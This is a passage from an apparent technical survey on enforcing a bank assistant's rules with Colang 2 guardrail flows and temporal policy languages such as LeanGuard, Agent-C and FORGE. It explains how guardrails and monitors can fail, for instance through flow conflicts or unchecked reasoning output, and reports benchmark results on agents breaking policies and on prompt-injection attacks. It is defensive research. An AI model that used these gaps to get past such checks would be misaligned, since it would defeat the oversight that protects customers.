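A flow that restarts only when it ends can miss a repeated message. In an example from NVIDIA's *More on Flows*, a flow answers "Hi" and then waits for "Bye". If the user writes "Hi" again before "Bye", the flow doesn't answer, because it is still waiting for "Bye". The developer can prevent this by adding a label that makes the runtime start a new copy of the flow before the first one ends.

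At any moment, a Colang 2 flow has finished, has failed or is still running. These states resemble the verdicts "satisfied", "violated" and "undecided", but a flow can also fail because it lost a conflict with another flow. According to NVIDIA's *Defining Flows*, two flows that react to the same message can both advance if they trigger the same action. If they trigger different actions, the runtime carries out only one, and the other flow fails.

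The runtime chooses the flow with the more specific match. A match that lists all of an event's values scores 1, and each value it leaves out multiplies the score by 0.9. A match that lists two of five values therefore scores 0.9³ = 0.729. If the scores are equal, the runtime chooses at random.

Choosing the flow with the more specific match is a bad way to decide between a safety rule and a service. Suppose one flow waits for any message from an unverified customer and asks for the passcode, and another waits for the exact words "What is my balance?" and states the balance. In NVIDIA's example of such a pair, the general match scores 0.9 and the exact one scores 1, so the assistant would state the balance. The developer can lower the priority of the service flow but cannot raise that of the safety flow above the normal level. NVIDIA suggests improving a general match by adding a pattern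 that fits every text, but that would only produce a tie, and the assistant would then ask for the passcode about half the time.

Flows in separate "interaction loops" don't compete. Separating the flows would not help here either, because the assistant would then ask for the passcode and also state the balance.

### What the model decides when no flow matches

Colang 2 uses a language model only where the script specifies it, which many scripts do with the line `activate llm continuation`. According to NVIDIA's *Make use of Large Language Models (LLM)*, the runtime does not call the model if a message exactly matches an expected wording. For any other message, the model looks for a suitable intent among those that flows are waiting for. If none fits, the model can write a new flow, which the runtime then executes.

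NVIDIA's *LLM Flows* shows that the model can also generate flows that the script calls but nobody has defined. In one example, the script calls `bot ask about hobbies`, and the model supplies the question "What are your hobbies?" This is convenient for small talk, but if a developer misspells the name of a safety check, the model may generate a flow under the misspelled name, and the real check never runs. `llm continuation` switches on all of these mechanisms together, so the bank should activate the ones it needs individually and leave off the generation of undefined flows.

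### Steering the model and binding it

Some parts of a Colang script only influence what the model writes. NVIDIA's *Bot Message Instructions* explains that the runtime copies a flow's description into the prompt in Colang 2, and a comment above a bot message in Colang 1.0. The bank could write "Never state a balance before login" in such a comment. The model would probably follow this instruction most of the time, but no program would check whether it had. The model also receives example flows when it chooses a next step, and these influence its choice in the same way.

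Code enforces a rule on the model when it decides whether to send a finished reply. In Colang 2, the developer writes such a rule as a flow called `output rails`, and `abort` makes the flow fail, which stops the reply. NVIDIA's *Input Rails* uses the same pattern for customer messages. A language model judges whether the message is appropriate, and if the answer is no, the script sends a refusal and aborts. The judgement may be wrong, but the script follows it regardless of what the chat model would have replied.

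A dialog flow with a fixed text lies between the two. Once it runs, the assistant sends exactly that text, but whether it runs depends on the intent. So `answer balance` as a whole only steers the chat, even though each of its steps could be fixed. R1 therefore belongs in an output rail, perhaps with a dialog flow before it to make blocked replies less common.

### Which engine remembers the conversation

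The toolkit has two engines, LLMRails and IORails. NVIDIA's *Engine Feature Support* states that LLMRails runs both versions of Colang and maintains the state of the conversation across turns. IORails is faster but stateless, and it runs only input, output and tool rails. It does not execute dialog flows or the developer's own Python functions. It accepts Colang 1.0 configurations but does not run their flows.

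According to NVIDIA's *Rail Engine Support*, IORails passes only the current user message and the current reply to a built-in input or output check. This is enough for R2, and the toolkit has a ready-made pattern check for it. R1, R4 and R6 require LLMRails. By default, the toolkit uses IORails if it can run the configuration and LLMRails otherwise, but a developer can explicitly select LLMRails.

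Checks on individual tools, such as a limit on the arguments of a payment call, run only on IORails. The toolkit reports an error at startup if a configuration combines them with a feature that needs LLMRails. To use such a feature, the bank would have to put its payment checks in the payment tool itself, which is also where OpenAI recommends putting them.

On both engines, output rails do not check the model's reasoning, the notes that some models write before they answer. IORails may return this reasoning at the start of the message, depending on how the application calls it. An application that displays the reasoning could show the customer an unchecked card number.

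With Colang 2, the application also has to preserve the memory between steps. The runtime returns a state object after each step, and the application must pass it back at the next one. If the application starts with a fresh object instead, the record of the identity check is lost and the customer has to log in again, but the total of promised refunds also resets to zero.

### Four of the bank's rules as flows

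The following Colang 2 flows implement R1, R2, R4 and R6 as sketches. They use NVIDIA's standard library and assume that the login system sends the events `IdentityVerified` and `LoggedOut`. The main flow sets up the memory:

```
flow main
  global $verified
  global $promised
  global $open
  global $replies
  $verified = False
  $promised = 0
  $open = False
  $replies = 0
  activate tracking identity
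  activate counting replies
  activate automating intent detection
  activate continuation on unhandled user intent
  activate generating user intent for unhandled user utterance
  wait indefinitely

flow output rails $output_text
  check deadline $output_text
  check card number $output_text
  check balance $output_text
  check refunds $output_text
```

The first eight lines of `main` create four variables that all flows can share and set their starting values. Two flows that record what happens come next, followed by three library flows that let the model recognise intents and answer. The last line keeps `main` from ending. Without a waiting statement, `main` would run once. If a developer later added one, `main` would restart whenever it reached its end and reset the refund total to zero.

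The flow `output rails` runs four checks in order on each candidate reply. It waits for each check to finish, so if one fails, `output rails` fails too and the reply is not sent.

R2 needs no variable:

```
flow check card number $text
  if search("(\d[ -]?){16}", $text)
    bot say "I can't show full card numbers."
    abort
```

The second line looks for sixteen digits, with or without spaces or hyphens between them. If it finds them, the third line sends a refusal and the fourth stops the candidate reply. The rail also blocks replies that contain a German IBAN, which has twenty digits, so the bank would have to refine the pattern.

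R1 requires a flow that remembers the login and a check that uses it:

```
flow tracking identity
  global $verified
  while True
    when IdentityVerified()
      $verified = True
    or when LoggedOut()
      $verified = False

flow check balance $text
  global $verified
  if not $verified
    $clean = ..."Answer True if this reply states no balance, otherwise False: '{$text}'"
    if not ($clean == True)
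      bot say "Please enter your passcode first."
      abort
```

In `tracking identity`, the `while` line repeats the block below it forever. On each pass, the flow waits for whichever of the two events comes first and sets `$verified` accordingly. Colang has no "since" operator, so the programmer has to write code to store the one bit that a monitor generated from R1's formula would keep automatically.

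The check first reads this bit and immediately passes any reply to a verified customer. For anyone else, the three dots call a language model to judge whether the reply is free of balances. If the result is anything but `True`, the last two lines prompt for the passcode and stop the reply.

The comparison with `True` matters because, as NVIDIA warns, a script has no explicit control over the format of the model's answer. NVIDIA's input rail uses the shorter test `if not $input_safe`. If the model returned the word "False" as text, that test would let the message through, because Colang follows Python's rules and Python treats any non-empty text as true. The model's prompt also contains a default context, so the customer's earlier messages may influence the judgement. The developer can change that context or replace the question with a Python function that reads only the reply.

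R4 keeps a running total:

```
flow check refunds $text
  global $promised
  $amount = await PromisedRefundAction(text=$text)
  if $promised + $amount > 200
    bot say "I have to pass this refund to a colleague."
    abort
  $promised = $promised + $amount
```

The third line calls a Python function, written by the bank, that extracts the promised amount from the reply and returns zero if there is none. The `if` block stops a promise that would take the total above 200 euros. Otherwise, the last line adds the amount to the total. This check comes last in `output rails` so that a reply blocked by another check doesn't count towards the total.

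The bank could instead add the amount in a flow that waits for the library event `bot said something`, which arrives only after the assistant has finished a message. Then the total would never include an unsent promise. But adding the amount slightly too early is safer, because if this flow were still waiting for the Python function when the next promise went out, it would miss that promise, and the assistant could exceed the limit.

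R6 takes three flows:

```
flow input rails $input_text
  global $open
  global $replies
  $complaint = await IsComplaintAction(text=$input_text)
  if $complaint and not $open
    $open = True
    $replies = 0

flow counting replies
  global $open
  global $replies
  $text = await bot said something
  if $open
    $replies = $replies + 1
  if search("REF-\d{6}", $text)
    $open = False

flow check deadline $text
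  global $open
  global $replies
  if $open and $replies >= 2 and not search("REF-\d{6}", $text)
    $case = await OpenCaseAction()
    if $case
      bot say "Your reference number is {$case}."
    abort
```

The input rail calls a Python function to check whether the message is a complaint. If it is and no complaint is already open, the last two lines open one and set the count to zero. The rail never aborts, so every message continues to the assistant.

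After each reply, `counting replies` adds one to the count if a complaint is open, and closes the complaint if the reply contained a reference number. The check then only needs to act on a third reply without a number. It requests a real number from the complaints system, sends it if there is one, and stops the original reply in either case. In the example chat, the third reply passes because it contains a number. An invented number would also pass, so a real bank should look the number up.

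A dialog flow that waits for the intent `user complained` has two drawbacks compared with an input rail, although it would look more natural. It can miss a complaint, because the model assigns each message to one intent, and "You charged me twice, and what's my balance?" has two. A flow that only counts complaints may also leave the customer without an answer, because the library flow that lets the model answer reacts only to intents that no other flow handles.

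The four checks also interfere with each other in one case. If the third reply contains both a reference number and a card number, it passes `check deadline`, but `check card number` then blocks it and sends a refusal. The refusal becomes the third reply, and it has no reference number. To prevent this, the other checks must send nothing while a complaint is open and the count is two.

These flows must declare every variable they share as `global`. NVIDIA's *Working with Variables & Expressions* explains that without this declaration, a flow creates a local variable that hides the shared one. If a developer forgot it for `$open` in the input rail, opening a complaint would not change the value that the other flows read, and the deadline would silently stop working.

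### Waiting for something that does not happen

A `match` statement can wait for an event, but not for the absence of one. The flows above get around this with variables. `$verified` is false when no valid login has occurred, and an ordinary `if` can test its value.

Alternatively, a rail can use a `when` block, which NVIDIA's *Flow control* describes as waiting for several events or flows at once, following the branch of whichever comes first and stopping the others. If one of them is a timer, its branch runs only if none of the others happens first. NVIDIA's *Timing Flows* describes `wait`, which can serve as the timer, and flows that detect when the user or the assistant has been silent for a given number of seconds.

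The version of R6 that allows ten minutes becomes:

```
flow complaint deadline
  match ComplaintOpened()
  when ReferenceSent()
    pass
  or when wait 580
    $case = await OpenCaseAction()
    bot say "Your reference number is {$case}."
```

The other flows would send the two events whenever they open or close a complaint. If `ReferenceSent` arrives within 580 seconds, `pass` does nothing and the flow ends. Otherwise, the flow gets a number and sends it, which leaves twenty seconds for the complaints system. The flow must be active before the complaint arrives, and the application must keep the runtime running while the customer is silent.

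R5 has no deadline, so the race has no second runner. A flow for R5 could wait for `ReferenceSent`, but if no number ever came, it would just go on waiting and never report a violation. The useful version drops the waiting and does the work:

```
flow answering complaints
  match ComplaintOpened()
  $case = await OpenCaseAction()
  bot say "Your reference number is {$case}."
```

This flow is an instruction to act. It usually makes R5 true, but it does not check whether R5 holds. If the complaints system is down or another flow wins a conflict, the customer gets no number, and no statement in the script can detect that she will never get one.

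### How much a script can compute

Colang can express any rule about the past that a program can check, provided the program always finishes. A script can add every event to a list and, before each reply, pass the list to a Python function that checks whether the reply would complete a bad prefix. Colang 2 can do this without Python, because it has whole numbers, conditions and `while` loops, and Marvin Minsky showed in the 1960s that a program with two unbounded counters can simulate any computer.

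R3 uses this power because its script has to keep a growing set of withdrawn items. The version of R6 in which every complaint must have its own number also uses it. In that version, the label that starts a new copy of a flow gives each complaint a copy with its own local variables, and the number of copies has no upper limit.

So there is little doubt that Colang can express R1 and R4. In practice, the bank will have more trouble with complaints that the labeler misses and with flows that interfere with each other. It also cannot rely on a tool to find all such problems, because by Rice's theorem no algorithm can decide, for every script in a language as powerful as Colang, whether the script enforces R1.

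Analysis becomes possible if the developer uses only part of the language. A script is a finite automaton, apart from its timing, if it meets these conditions:

- It has a fixed number of flows, none of which calls itself or starts an unlimited number of copies.
- Every variable has a finite range, such as true and false or the numbers from 0 to 200.
- Events carry values from a fixed list.
- Python functions and the language model supply only answers from a fixed list, which the analysis treats as input from outside.

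The state of the whole script is then the current position in each flow and the values of the variables. `match`, `when`, `if` and `while` only move the script from one state to another. Ten flows with five positions each have 5¹⁰, or about ten million, combinations of positions, which a model checker can often search completely. Where the runtime chooses at random or the language model gives an answer, the checker tries every possible outcome.

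The flows for R1, R2, R4 and R6 fit these conditions if refunds are in whole euros, the labelers return fixed kinds of answers, and the analysis replaces reference numbers with "number" or "no number". A checker could then find the refusal that breaks R6, but it would need an exact description of how the runtime behaves. NVIDIA lists the lack of a formal language description among the limitations of Colang 1.0.

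## What temporal policy languages can express

To enforce R1 in Colang, the bank has to write code that remembers the identity check, but in a language with the operator "since" it only has to write the rule. Researchers have recently built several languages whose rules can refer to earlier events, most of them for an agent's tool calls.

Such a language also works for chat if the bank treats sending a reply as a tool call. The call's arguments would be the text and the labeler's findings, such as that the reply states a balance or promises 60 euros. These findings can be wrong, unlike the arguments of a real tool call.

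### Past-time logic for conversations

Itay Cohen, Klaus Havelund, Moran Omer and Doron Peled presented TemporalGuard, which they designed for chat, in the 2026 paper *Temporal guardrails for LLM conversations*. According to *SoK*, TemporalGuard's safety rules use past-time temporal logic, which has operators such as "once" and "since" but none about the future. This logic can state, for example, the rule "no silent failure in crisis mode".

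R1 and R2 can be expressed in this logic as written, and so can the versions of R5 and R7 that have a closing event. SpecGuard, by Li and colleagues, uses only the operators "eventually" and "next".

R6 also fits, although the logic has no counter. Let *N* mean "this event is a reply without a reference number", and let "previous *p*" mean that *p* held one position earlier. The formula then counts in steps:

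- *A*₁ = *N* and previous (not reference since complaint)
- *A*₂ = *N* and previous (not reference since *A*₁)
- *A*₃ = *N* and previous (not reference since *A*₂)

R6 is *always not A*₃. In the example chat, *A*₁ holds at position 7 and *A*₂ at position 9. The reply at position 11 contains a number, so *A*₃ never holds.

R4 can be expressed in the same way, but this is hardly practical. As *SoK* points out, this logic cannot add numbers, so a rule about totals needs a finite encoding. If amounts are in whole euros, the bank could use one proposition for each amount and one subformula *T*ₖ for each total from 1 to 201. *T*ₖ means that the promises so far add up to at least *k* euros. It holds if, at some point so far, the assistant promised *x* euros and either *x* was at least *k* or *T*ₖ₋ₓ already held just before. R4 is then *always not T*₂₀₁. This formula would be hard to review, and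 raising the limit to 250 euros would add fifty more subformulas.

R3 works only for a fixed list of data items, with one formula for each.

### Rules about the current action

An AgentSpec rule has a trigger, a predicate and an action. For R2, the trigger would be a reply about to go out, the predicate would check the text for sixteen digits, and the action would stop the reply.

*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* classifies AgentSpec as a language for rules about the current call. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes it as checking the sequence of actions so far, though without formal guarantees. The two descriptions are compatible if a predicate is ordinary code that can read the record. A developer could then write a predicate that searches the record for an identity check and a later logout. This would work,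 but the rule would contain only the predicate's name, so anyone checking whether R1 treats logouts correctly would have to read the code.

### Time windows, scopes and a proved evaluator

*LeanGuard* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) checks every proposed tool call against a policy written in Lean 4, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs. LeanGuard's temporal operators are "previous", "once" and "since". A rule can limit each operator to a time window, so the bank could require an identity check within the last fifteen minutes.

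A rule can also limit an operator to events that share a user, a conversation or a resource, so that an approval for one order does not cover another. This limit solves the problem with R3, because the monitor can evaluate "once withdrawn" over the events about one data item, even if nobody listed that item in advance.

A LeanGuard policy combines three kinds of rules. It allows a call only if at least one permit applies, every relevant requirement holds, no prohibition applies, and the evaluation produces no error. If the consent database is down, a simpler monitor might find no record of withdrawn consent and let the assistant mention a phone number, but LeanGuard treats the missing data as an error and denies the call.

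Sankar and colleagues also proved that the program evaluating the policy agrees with an independent definition of the logic. They read the history from the newest event to the oldest, which turns "once" into "eventually" and "since" into "until" and let them use an existing Lean library for ordinary temporal logic. The proof holds for every possible history, but it doesn't show whether the facts the monitor receives are accurate or whether the bank chose the right rules.

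LeanGuard was tested on τ²-bench, a collection of customer-service tasks, with five Qwen models. Without a guard, the agents made at least 33 calls that changed data and broke the formal policy. With LeanGuard they made none, as the design guarantees. The agents completed 72.7% of tasks without the guard and 68.9% with it when they learned only that a call had failed. When they also received the broken rule and a hint, they completed 70.9%, which was not significantly different from the unguarded rate.

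With LeanGuard and hints, no conversations violated the formal policy, but a language model that judged them against the benchmark's full written policy still flagged 6.5%, compared with 9.7% without a guard. The formal policy covers only the requirements that a check on tool calls can enforce, and the judge may also have made mistakes.

LeanGuard's results on τ²-bench also suggest how often history matters. Of the 1,702 calls it stopped, 411 lacked a required earlier event or came in the wrong order, although 164 of these broke only two rules that were stricter than the benchmark's own policy. Another 338 calls lacked the customer's confirmation, which is also a fact about the past.

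On DTap, a benchmark of attacks on agents, LeanGuard reduced the success rate of direct attacks from 57.9% to 5.9%. But success on harmless tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%, because the researchers let the agent read data but not change anything. These results reflect that choice of permissions more than the policy language.

LeanGuard's treatment of confirmations may be the part most useful to the bank. The customer confirms on a trusted screen, and the confirmation is valid once, for exactly the proposed action. A report from the agent or a tool that the customer confirmed is not enough. The bank could similarly offer a button for withdrawing consent, but it would still need a labeler for customers who withdraw consent by typing in the chat.

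### Conditions that link two events

R1 has a gap that has not mattered so far. It requires an identity check before a balance, but does not require that the balance belong to the person who passed the check, so a customer could log in as herself and ask for her neighbour's balance.

Agent-C, the system by Kamath and colleagues, can close such gaps. Its rules are first-order, meaning that they can compare the values in different events. In one example, a shop's assistant may look up an order only if an earlier call identified the customer and the order belongs to that same customer. The language has five predicates:

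| Predicate | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Before | A call is allowed only after a certain other call. |
| After | A call must be followed by a certain other call. |
| Seq | Two calls must occur in a given order. |
| Forall | Every call to a tool must meet a condition. |
| Exists | At least one call to a tool must meet a condition. |

A rule can also query the current state of a tool. This matters for R1 because "Before" requires only that an identity check happened at some point, so the rule is still satisfied after the customer logs out. The bank would instead write a "Forall" rule requiring the login system to report an active session at each reply that states a balance.

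Agent-C applies the rules while the model is writing:

1. The model generates the name of a tool and then its arguments.
2. Agent-C adds the proposed call to the trace and translates the trace and the rules into a logical formula.
3. A solver, a program that searches for values that make a formula true, checks whether the rules can be satisfied.
4. If not, Agent-C discards the call and lets the model generate another.

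With open models, the system can go back to the start of the call without processing the whole prompt again. Commercial providers don't expose the necessary probabilities, so the system has to prompt their models again. After a set number of failures, it records an error.

Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on simulated customer service for a shop and an airline. They measured conformance, the share of cases in which the agent followed the rules, and utility, the share of tasks it completed without breaking the rules.

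| Model | Conformance, no guard | Conformance, Agent-C | Utility, no guard | Utility, Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.4% | 100% | 71.8% | 75.2% |
| GPT-5 | 83.7% | 100% | 66.1% | 70.6% |

Perfect conformance is expected, because the solver rejects every call that does not conform. The rise in utility is more interesting, but utility excludes tasks completed by breaking a rule, so an agent forced to take the permitted route can score higher even if it completes no more tasks overall.

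Open models averaged 37.79% conformance without a guard, 82.27% with AgentSpec, and 73.8% with DynaGuard, which uses a language model as the judge. Rules about the current action prevented most violations here, and Agent-C's rules about history prevented the rest.

Less of this applies to chat than with LeanGuard, because the solver works on structured calls and cannot determine whether an unfinished sentence is about to state a balance. The bank could let the assistant state balances only through a structured call such as `tell_balance(account)`, which software turns into text. The bank would still need the gate for balances in ordinary sentences.

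Agent-C's formal model also treats a message to the user as the end of the run, when the system checks whether any "After" duty is still open. This is sensible for an agent that works alone and then reports back. In the bank's chat, however, R5 would require a reference number before the next reply, so the bank would have to move the check to the event that closes the session.

### Where the information came from

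The assistant may mention a phone number that it did not read in the customer's message. Suppose one model summarises the customer's file, a second uses the summary to write a case note, and a third answers the customer from the note. A rule about where the number came from has to cover chains like this of any length.

Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, use Datalog for this purpose, a language originally developed for querying databases. Their system, FORGE, records events and the dependencies between them. A Datalog rule has a conclusion on the left and its conditions on the right, and it may be recursive, meaning that it refers to its own conclusion. The bank could write:

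```
Carries(e, d) :- Contains(e, d).
Carries(e, d) :- DependsOn(e, f), Carries(f, d).
Deny(a) :- Reply(a), Carries(a, d), Withdrawn(d).
```

The first two lines define an event as carrying a data item if it contains the item or depends on another event that carries it. The third line blocks a reply that carries an item for which the customer has withdrawn consent. Recursion adds expressive power because no first-order formula about single dependencies can express a chain of unlimited length.

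FORGE's dependencies also handle agents that work at the same time. Two events may have no meaningful order if neither could have influenced the other, and FORGE leaves such events unordered. A monitor that reads a single list of events would have to put them in an arbitrary order.

On the AgentDojo benchmark, FORGE stopped attacks about as well as a conventional information-flow tracking system and preserved substantially more of the agent's usefulness.

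In a chat with a single model, however, the rule above would block far too much. FORGE treats an event as dependent on everything that might have influenced it, and every earlier message might have influenced the model's next reply. Once the customer has typed her phone number and then withdrawn consent, the rule would block every later reply, even one about opening hours, because each would count as dependent on the number. The recursive rule is useful only if the bank splits the work between separate models or programs, so that some of them never receive the number. Within one conversation, a labeler still has to decide whether a reply mentions the number.

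### R1, R3 and R4 in two languages

The following rules use LeanGuard's operators but not Lean's syntax. Each rule gives the conditions that must be met before a certain kind of reply may be sent.

```
Reply that states a balance:
    (not logout) since verified        in this conversation

Reply that mentions item d:
    not once withdraw(d)               in this customer's whole history

Reply that promises x euros:
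    promised_so_far + x <= 200         in this conversation
```

The same rules in Datalog look quite different:

```
Deny(a)     :- StatesBalance(a), not LoggedIn(a).
LoggedIn(a) :- Reply(a), Verified(v), not Undone(v).
Undone(v)   :- Verified(v), Logout(l), Earlier(v, l).

Deny(a) :- Reply(a), Mentions(a, d), Withdrawn(d).

Deny(a) :- Promises(a, x), PromisedSoFar(t), x + t > 200.
```

Datalog has no "since", so R1 has to name the events. A logout undoes any earlier identity check, and the customer is logged in if some check has not been undone. The bank's software has to supply the order of the events and limit the login facts to the current session. R3 is shorter in Datalog because variables such as *d* are part of the language and need no separate scope.

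In both versions of R4, ordinary code keeps the total. LeanGuard's predicates are Lean programs, so the bank could prove that this code adds correctly. FORGE allows calls to outside functions, but its guarantees then depend on those functions being correct.

The languages also differ in how they handle missing facts. Datalog treats everything it cannot derive as false. This is safe for R1, because a customer with no recorded identity check counts as logged out, but unsafe for R3, because the reply goes out when no withdrawal is recorded. LeanGuard avoids this problem if it can detect that data are missing.

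The next table compares the languages on R1 to R7, assuming that rules can apply both to sending a reply and to closing a session. "Yes" means the language's own constructs can express the rule once the labeler has supplied the propositions. "With code" means ordinary code must first compute something from the history, such as the login status or a total.

| Rule | AgentSpec | TemporalGuard's logic | LeanGuard | Agent-C | FORGE |
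|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1: balance only with a valid identity check | With code | Yes | Yes | With code | Yes |
| R2: no full card number | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| R3: no mention after consent is withdrawn | With code | For a fixed list of items | Yes | With code | Yes |
| R4: refunds of at most 200 euros | With code | With 201 subformulas | With code | With code | With code |
| R5: a number for every complaint by closing | With code | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
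| R6: a number within three replies | With code | Yes | With code | With code | Yes |
| R7: disclosure by closing | With code | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A richer language can be worse at expressing some policies. TemporalGuard's logic cannot compare values as Agent-C can, but it expresses R1 directly, which Agent-C does not.

### The case for several monitors

The bank could use one language for every rule or choose a suitable one for each. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (Ferrando, 2026) argues for the second option. In its example, an agent that responds to computer failures needs approval and a recent backup before it changes anything, and it must not send its report to the wrong address. The approval and backup requirement concerns the order of events, so it suits temporal logic. Ordinary code is better for checking the report's text and destination. The two monitors need different inputs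 and may have different sets of verdicts.

Ferrando's system, AgenticRV, therefore separates the monitors from the software that observes and controls the agent. Each monitor receives its own selection of events. The system translates all verdicts into a common form, such as "permit", "reject" or "inconclusive", and a fixed policy determines the action when verdicts conflict. The bank could check card numbers with a pattern, R1 with past-time logic and R4 with a counter, and block a reply if any monitor returns "reject".

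The selection of events has to preserve every distinction the rule depends on. A window of recent turns fails essentially this condition for R1. Ferrando adds that filtering can change the meaning of a rule that counts events. If the bank saves computing time by hiding short replies from the monitor for R6, "One moment, please" no longer counts as one of the three replies.

Combining monitors that track different kinds of events can also cause problems. A monitor that audits attempts should remain at "violated" after the assistant has tried to send a card number, even if the gate blocked the reply. But if the gate uses that verdict, it will block every later reply. The gate needs to check only whether the current reply is permitted, given what has actually been sent.

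AgenticRV makes it easy to use a simple language where that is enough, and simple rules are easier to check for mistakes. But separate monitors miss conflicts between their rules, so someone would have to put all the rules in one language and look for conflicts before the conversation starts.

### What expressiveness costs

Applying a rule to one conversation usually takes little computation, even in a rich language. FORGE's rules always produce a verdict on a finite set of facts if the outside functions work as expected, and the time grows only polynomially with the number of facts. Analysing the rules in advance is much harder. For example, the bank might want to check whether a rule can ever fire, because one that never can probably contains a mistake, such as a misspelled event name.

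In *What Can Be Enforced?*, Ray proves that if policies can have two counters that go up and down and that rules can test for zero, no algorithm can determine for every policy whether a given rule can ever fire. As with Colang, the reason is that two such counters can simulate any computer. For any program on a two-counter machine, a policy can treat each instruction as an event and allow an event only if it is the instruction the program would run next. Another rule fires at the program's last instruction. That rule can fire if and only if the program eventually stops, and Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no algorithm can decide this for every program.

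A bank could unintentionally end up with two such counters. One might count open complaints, and the other might count refunds promised but not yet paid. Both go up and down, and a rule about closing an account might well require both to be zero.

Ray also identifies a fragment with caps and revocation for which the question is in PSPACE. This means that an algorithm can answer it with an amount of memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the policy, although it may take exponential time. R4 has a cap, and R3 lets the customer revoke a permission. A cap helps because it leaves only finitely many situations to consider. For R1, R3 with ten data items, R4, R6 and R7 together, the monitor's memory has

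2 × 1,024 × 201 × 4 × 2 = 3,293,184

possible states, which a computer can search quickly. The bank could therefore make its two counters harmless by capping them, for example at 1,000 open complaints. It would have to decide what happens to complaint number 1,001.

AWS made this trade-off in a commercial product. Its policy language Cedar decides on each request separately, and tools can analyse Cedar policies automatically. Its newer language, Dogwood, adds conditions on a session's history. According to AWS's *Temporal policies*, every Cedar policy still works in Dogwood, and a developer can first run a temporal policy in a mode that only logs its decisions. But InfoQ (2026) reports that AWS built a separate language because policies with temporal conditions lose the automatic analysis. Decisions can also take longer as the event log grows. Ray's result for capped policies suggests that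 some of the automatic analysis could be recovered for a restricted set of temporal conditions.

Dogwood's history covers only one session, so R3 would require the bank to store withdrawals in an external database and supply them as facts about the current request.

*Tether* (2026) takes another approach to rich policies, letting an engineer ask whether a policy can lead to a certain bad state, such as one where a balance is sent after a logout. A language model then tries either to prove that this is impossible or to find a sequence of events that leads there. Lean checks the result and rejects any incorrect proof.

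The proofs use induction on the trace. For R1, one would show that the login bit is correct before the first event and that every possible event leaves it correct. *Tether*'s benchmark policy has 24 rules and many exceptions, enough for people to overlook an interaction among them.

The undecidability result still applies to this method. A search that runs long enough will find a path to a bad state if one is reachable, but if none is, the model may fail to prove this and leave the engineer without an answer. A bank can accept this limitation because it can rewrite a policy that nobody manages to prove safe.

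### From plain language to formulas

People usually write policies for the assistant in English, and someone has to translate them into formulas. If a translation is wrong, even an evaluator that has been proved correct will apply the wrong formula. Translation errors are separate from the labeler's errors and harder to notice, because they affect every conversation in the same way.

Language models can translate English into past-time formulas. In *End-to-End AI Generated Runtime Verification from Natural Language Specification*, Cohen and Peled (2024) had a model do this and then write the monitoring program, with prompts that made it check its own output. Having the model write the program adds an avoidable risk, because exact algorithms for turning such formulas into monitors have existed for more than two decades.

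*CaMeLoT* measured the translation step separately. For each of the 97 user tasks in AgentDojo, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to identify the actions the user was asking for. The model filled in one of ten templates, such as "*b* is allowed only after *a*", and ordinary code produced the formula. The resulting requirements contained exactly the right actions in 85 tasks, or 87.6%. Accepting actions that the model correctly described as conditional raises the figure to 88 tasks. In the banking tasks it was only 12 of 16.

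The templates did prevent errors of form. All 182 formulas were valid and used only known names. When four models wrote formulas directly, the number of tasks with no invalid formulas ranged from 12 of 97 for GPT-4.1 nano to 96 for Claude Haiku 4.5. But a valid formula can still be wrong, as in the tasks with the wrong actions.

The 87.6% figure also covers only the choice of actions, not their order. In a smaller test of 20 cases, the generated formulas matched handwritten ones and correctly separated good plans from bad ones. This is encouraging, although handwritten formulas can also contain mistakes. *CaMeLoT* gives an example policy that "An incident ticket must exist for all steps" and that the agent must resolve or escalate it before finishing. Its formula for this policy is *always (open → eventually closed)*. A plan that never opens a ticket satisfies the formula but breaks the policy.

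Templates can also limit what people ask for. R3 and R5 each fit one of the ten templates, but R1 fits only if "logged in" is supplied as a ready-made fact. Without it, the closest template is "a balance is allowed only after an identity check", which leaves out the logout. A bank employee who picked from the list might not notice the omission.

Some errors can be caught after translation. *LTLGUARD* (2026) uses automated reasoning to look for conflicts between the translated rules, and it would probably find the one between R3 and the duty to read the phone number back. It would miss a formula that is wrong but consistent with the other rules. Sankar and colleagues used a tool to draft their policies for τ²-bench and then corrected them by hand, producing 45 rules in 583 lines of Lean.

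The bank can also test each formula on example chats. The people who wrote the English rule can decide the correct verdicts without reading any logic. For R1, they would allow the balance at position 5 and refuse the one at position 14. The template that leaves out the logout would wrongly allow the balance at position 14.

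## Rules about many conversations, about averages and about facts outside the transcript

Suppose a customer mentions that she is Portuguese and asks for a refund of a late fee, and the assistant politely refuses. Rule R8 says that answers must not depend on a customer's stated nationality. The assistant has broken R8 if it would have given a Danish customer the refund, but not if it would have refused the same request from anyone. The transcript is the same in both cases, so neither a labeler nor a temporal formula can distinguish them.

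*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) develops a theory for such rules. A property, in the sense used so far, is a set of traces, and each trace obeys or breaks it on its own. The paper describes a system by the set of all traces the system can produce, and defines a hyperproperty as a set of such systems. R1 to R7 also fit this scheme, because a system is acceptable under them if each of its traces is. Under R8, whether one trace is acceptable depends on which other traces the system can produce.

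One of their main examples is noninterference, a rule for computers that handle secrets. It requires that commands from users with high security clearance not affect what users with low clearance observe. R8 has the same form, with the stated nationality in place of the high-clearance commands.

### A violation made of two conversations

We assume for now that the assistant always gives the same reply to the same conversation. A violation of R8 then consists of two chats in which the customers make the same request but state different nationalities, and only one gets the refund. Neither chat shows a violation on its own, but the two together prove one, because no later message or further chat can undo the difference.

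Clarkson and Schneider call such a rule a 2-safety hyperproperty, since two finite traces are always enough to show a violation. Some rules need more than two traces. Suppose someone gets the assistant to reveal one digit of a card number in each of sixteen chats. No single chat breaks R2, but together they reveal the whole number.

Finkbeiner, Hahn and colleagues (2018), in *Monitoring Hyperproperties*, write these rules in HyperLTL, which adds "for all traces" and "for some trace" to linear temporal logic. R8 becomes

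*for all traces π and π′: (same reply in π and π′) weak until (different request in π and π′)*,

where "request" means the customer's messages without the nationality. The weak until is needed because conversations drift apart. Once one customer says thank you and the other asks about mortgages, later replies may differ.

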